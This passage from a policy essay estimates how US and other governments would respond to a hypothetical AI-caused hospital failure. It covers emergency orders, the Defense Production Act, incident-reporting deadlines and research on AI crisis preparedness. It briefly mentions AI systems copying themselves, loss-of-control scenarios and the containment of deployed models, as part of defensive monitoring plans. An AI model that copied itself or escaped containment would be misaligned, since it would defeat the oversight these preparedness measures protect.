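| Cause and politics | American developer | Foreign developer |
|---|---|---|
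| Clear cause, president and Congress agree | 80% | 50% |
| Clear cause, president and Congress opposed | 35% | 20% |
| Disputed cause, president and Congress agree | 40% | 25% |
| Disputed cause, president and Congress opposed | 15% | 10% |

If there is an even chance of a clear cause, an even chance of political agreement, and a three in four chance that the developer is American, the overall chance that a law follows is a little under 40 percent. That is lower than the seven in ten in the earlier table, which probably overstates how often a law follows because most of its cases are famous. The percentages are judgements, and their ranking is more reliable than their exact values. The conditions also affect one another, because a president can oppose a law more easily while people still disagree about the cause.

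If the cause were clear, investigators might learn from the developer's logs within weeks what its system had done. Officials could then restrict that system, and legislators could describe a rule that might have prevented the deaths. If the cause were disputed, the developer would blame the hospitals' old software, the hospitals would blame the developer, and both might blame hackers. Congress would then be more likely to give hospitals money for computer security, which faces little opposition. That might be a good law, but it wouldn't change how AI developers are regulated.

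If the developer were foreign, officials could bar its services or impose sanctions within days. They could not make it hand over logs or shut down a model running abroad, so investigators might never establish what happened. Congress would probably pass legislation quickly, but mainly against foreign technology. American developers could argue that they were the country's best defence, which is why the table gives lower figures for a foreign developer.

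Political disagreement would affect the law most, because the new Democratic Congress would need many Republican votes to override President Trump's veto of a bill he opposed. The first order needs no vote in Congress, and committee chairs can call witnesses whatever the president thinks. Presidents can also change their minds after disasters, as George W. Bush did over the Department of Homeland Security.

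### If the government wants more AI, or more control of it

A government might also react to the hospital failure by loosening its limits on AI. If officials thought hackers had used an AI system, they might want hospitals to install AI tools that find and repair weaknesses, and might waive purchasing, privacy or testing rules to speed this up. The author estimates about a one-in-three chance that the United States would ease at least one such rule within six months, and a better than even chance if the attacker were foreign. The waivers could save lives, but they could also put poorly tested software into hospitals that had just suffered a software failure, much as the FDA's antibody policy let inaccurate tests onto the market.

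A government could also take closer control of AI companies. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put government orders first and to supply information. The Mercatus Center, a research institute that favours free markets, says the reach of these powers depends on the legal definition of "national defense". That definition includes homeland security, emergency preparedness and "any directly related activity", so a president could plausibly apply the Act to AI after an attack on hospitals. The president might reserve a company's computers for government work or demand early access to its models.

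Taking over a company would be much harder. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled less than two months later that no law allowed it, and the mills went back to their owners. The author estimates a less than 5 percent chance that a government would take over an AI developer in a comparable way after the hospital failure.

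A government could tighten some controls on AI while loosening others. For example, a president might restrict public access to a model while letting security agencies use it more. The first restrictions would come quickly, but officials might classify the evidence behind them, and people outside government could not then judge whether the restrictions fitted the cause of the harm. If Higgs is right that governments keep some of the powers they gain in a crisis, the agencies would try to keep their access after the danger had passed, so these powers should have an end date.

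### What governments would have to prepare

Researchers have begun to study which responses governments can improvise. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that officials should not prepare only for the disaster that seems most likely. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans for it did not account for people who spread COVID-19 without symptoms.

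One test pairs 65 actions a government might have to take with 28 scenarios. The scenarios cover biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control over an AI system and the use of AI to concentrate power. For each pair, raters judge whether the action would help, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, whether anything could replace it, and what damage it would do to others.

So far the team has rated only 13 of the 65, each at most twice and without outside raters. It judged that governments generally could not improvise 12 of those 13. Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 at once, so lacking any one of them could make the response fail. Existing institutions could handle more of the work after a cyberattack or a biological attack. Coordination helped in most scenarios but seldom decided the outcome. Containing a model already in use was needed less often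 but was more often decisive. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that these are informed guesses from a small pilot. Their cheapest recommendation, which doesn't depend much on the scores, is to decide now which institution would lead in each kind of AI crisis.

China has already put AI into its general emergency system. Its national plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, propose measures for each of the system's four phases:

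- To prevent emergencies, developers would state in advance which dangerous abilities in a model would trigger which safeguards.
- To detect them, companies would test models regularly and watch for suspicious requests, and data centres would look for AI systems copying themselves.
- To respond, companies would restrict or suspend a dangerous model, including for their own staff, and report the incident.
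- To recover, they would investigate without assigning blame, revise their safeguards and rehearse for the next emergency.

The paper concentrates on preventing and detecting dangers and says much less about how to respond once harm occurs. It also accepts that fixed thresholds work only for dangers somebody has foreseen. A developer could test its model carefully for help with biological weapons and still miss the behaviour that disabled a hospital.

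### Which step each preparation would shorten

**Incident reporting** would shorten the time before the first order. In the hospital case, a report from the developer could show within a day or two that separate failures had a common source, which officials might otherwise take weeks to discover. Zhang and colleagues compare the existing deadlines. The European Union's code of practice gives developers two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York will require one within 72 hours of a safety incident.

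American federal officials still lack a single place to collect AI incident reports, which was recommended in a 2025 Just Security article. They would also have to define an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) explains that the definition affects what people report and investigate. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes near misses, but recent laws tend to use narrower categories based on harm. A narrow definition would leave out small failures that come before large ones, like the unreported warning before Three Mile Island.

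**A standing investigator** would shorten the inquiry, by perhaps three to six months in the author's estimate, because it would already have powers and staff. It would save much less time if developers had not kept their logs. It could also publish preliminary facts while legislators were still deciding which explanation to believe.

**Emergency orders drafted and tested in advance** would improve the quality of the first order more than its speed. Lawyers could prepare a draft with spaces for the evidence, the scope, the end date and the conditions for lifting it. After his first drilling order, Salazar took 45 days to issue one that stated its reasons properly. An exercise with hospitals and developers would also reveal practical problems. For example, a sudden halt would harm hospitals that use the suspect model to run their wards.

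Some measures need a law first. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes automatic circuit breakers, which companies and officials could install now, from larger shutdowns that need authority in advance. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, supported by 11 other MPs, proposed letting ministers switch off AI systems or data centres that posed a "catastrophic risk", according to TechRound. Governments also need a plan for what follows a shutdown. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, warn against ending an emergency with "shallow, local patches", such as repairing only the system that failed.

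Having a bill already drafted would help Congress pass a law sooner, perhaps by two to six months, but only if Congress already wanted to act. The bills of 2026 are a start, and their sponsors could use the time before a disaster to settle the questions that would otherwise cause delay, above all what happens to state laws and who funds the regulator. They could also publish the evidence for each clause. The Iraq example is a reason to do this early, because after a disaster legislators may accept whichever plan is ready, and few will have time to check whether it fits the problem.

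**Reserve staff** would shorten the wait for a working regulator by perhaps three to six months. The government could keep a list of engineers, investigators and lawyers who had agreed to serve, and finish their background checks and security clearances before it needed them. TSA let screeners start work before their background checks were finished. Many of the likely candidates work for AI companies, so the terms of their appointment should stop them from judging their own employer.
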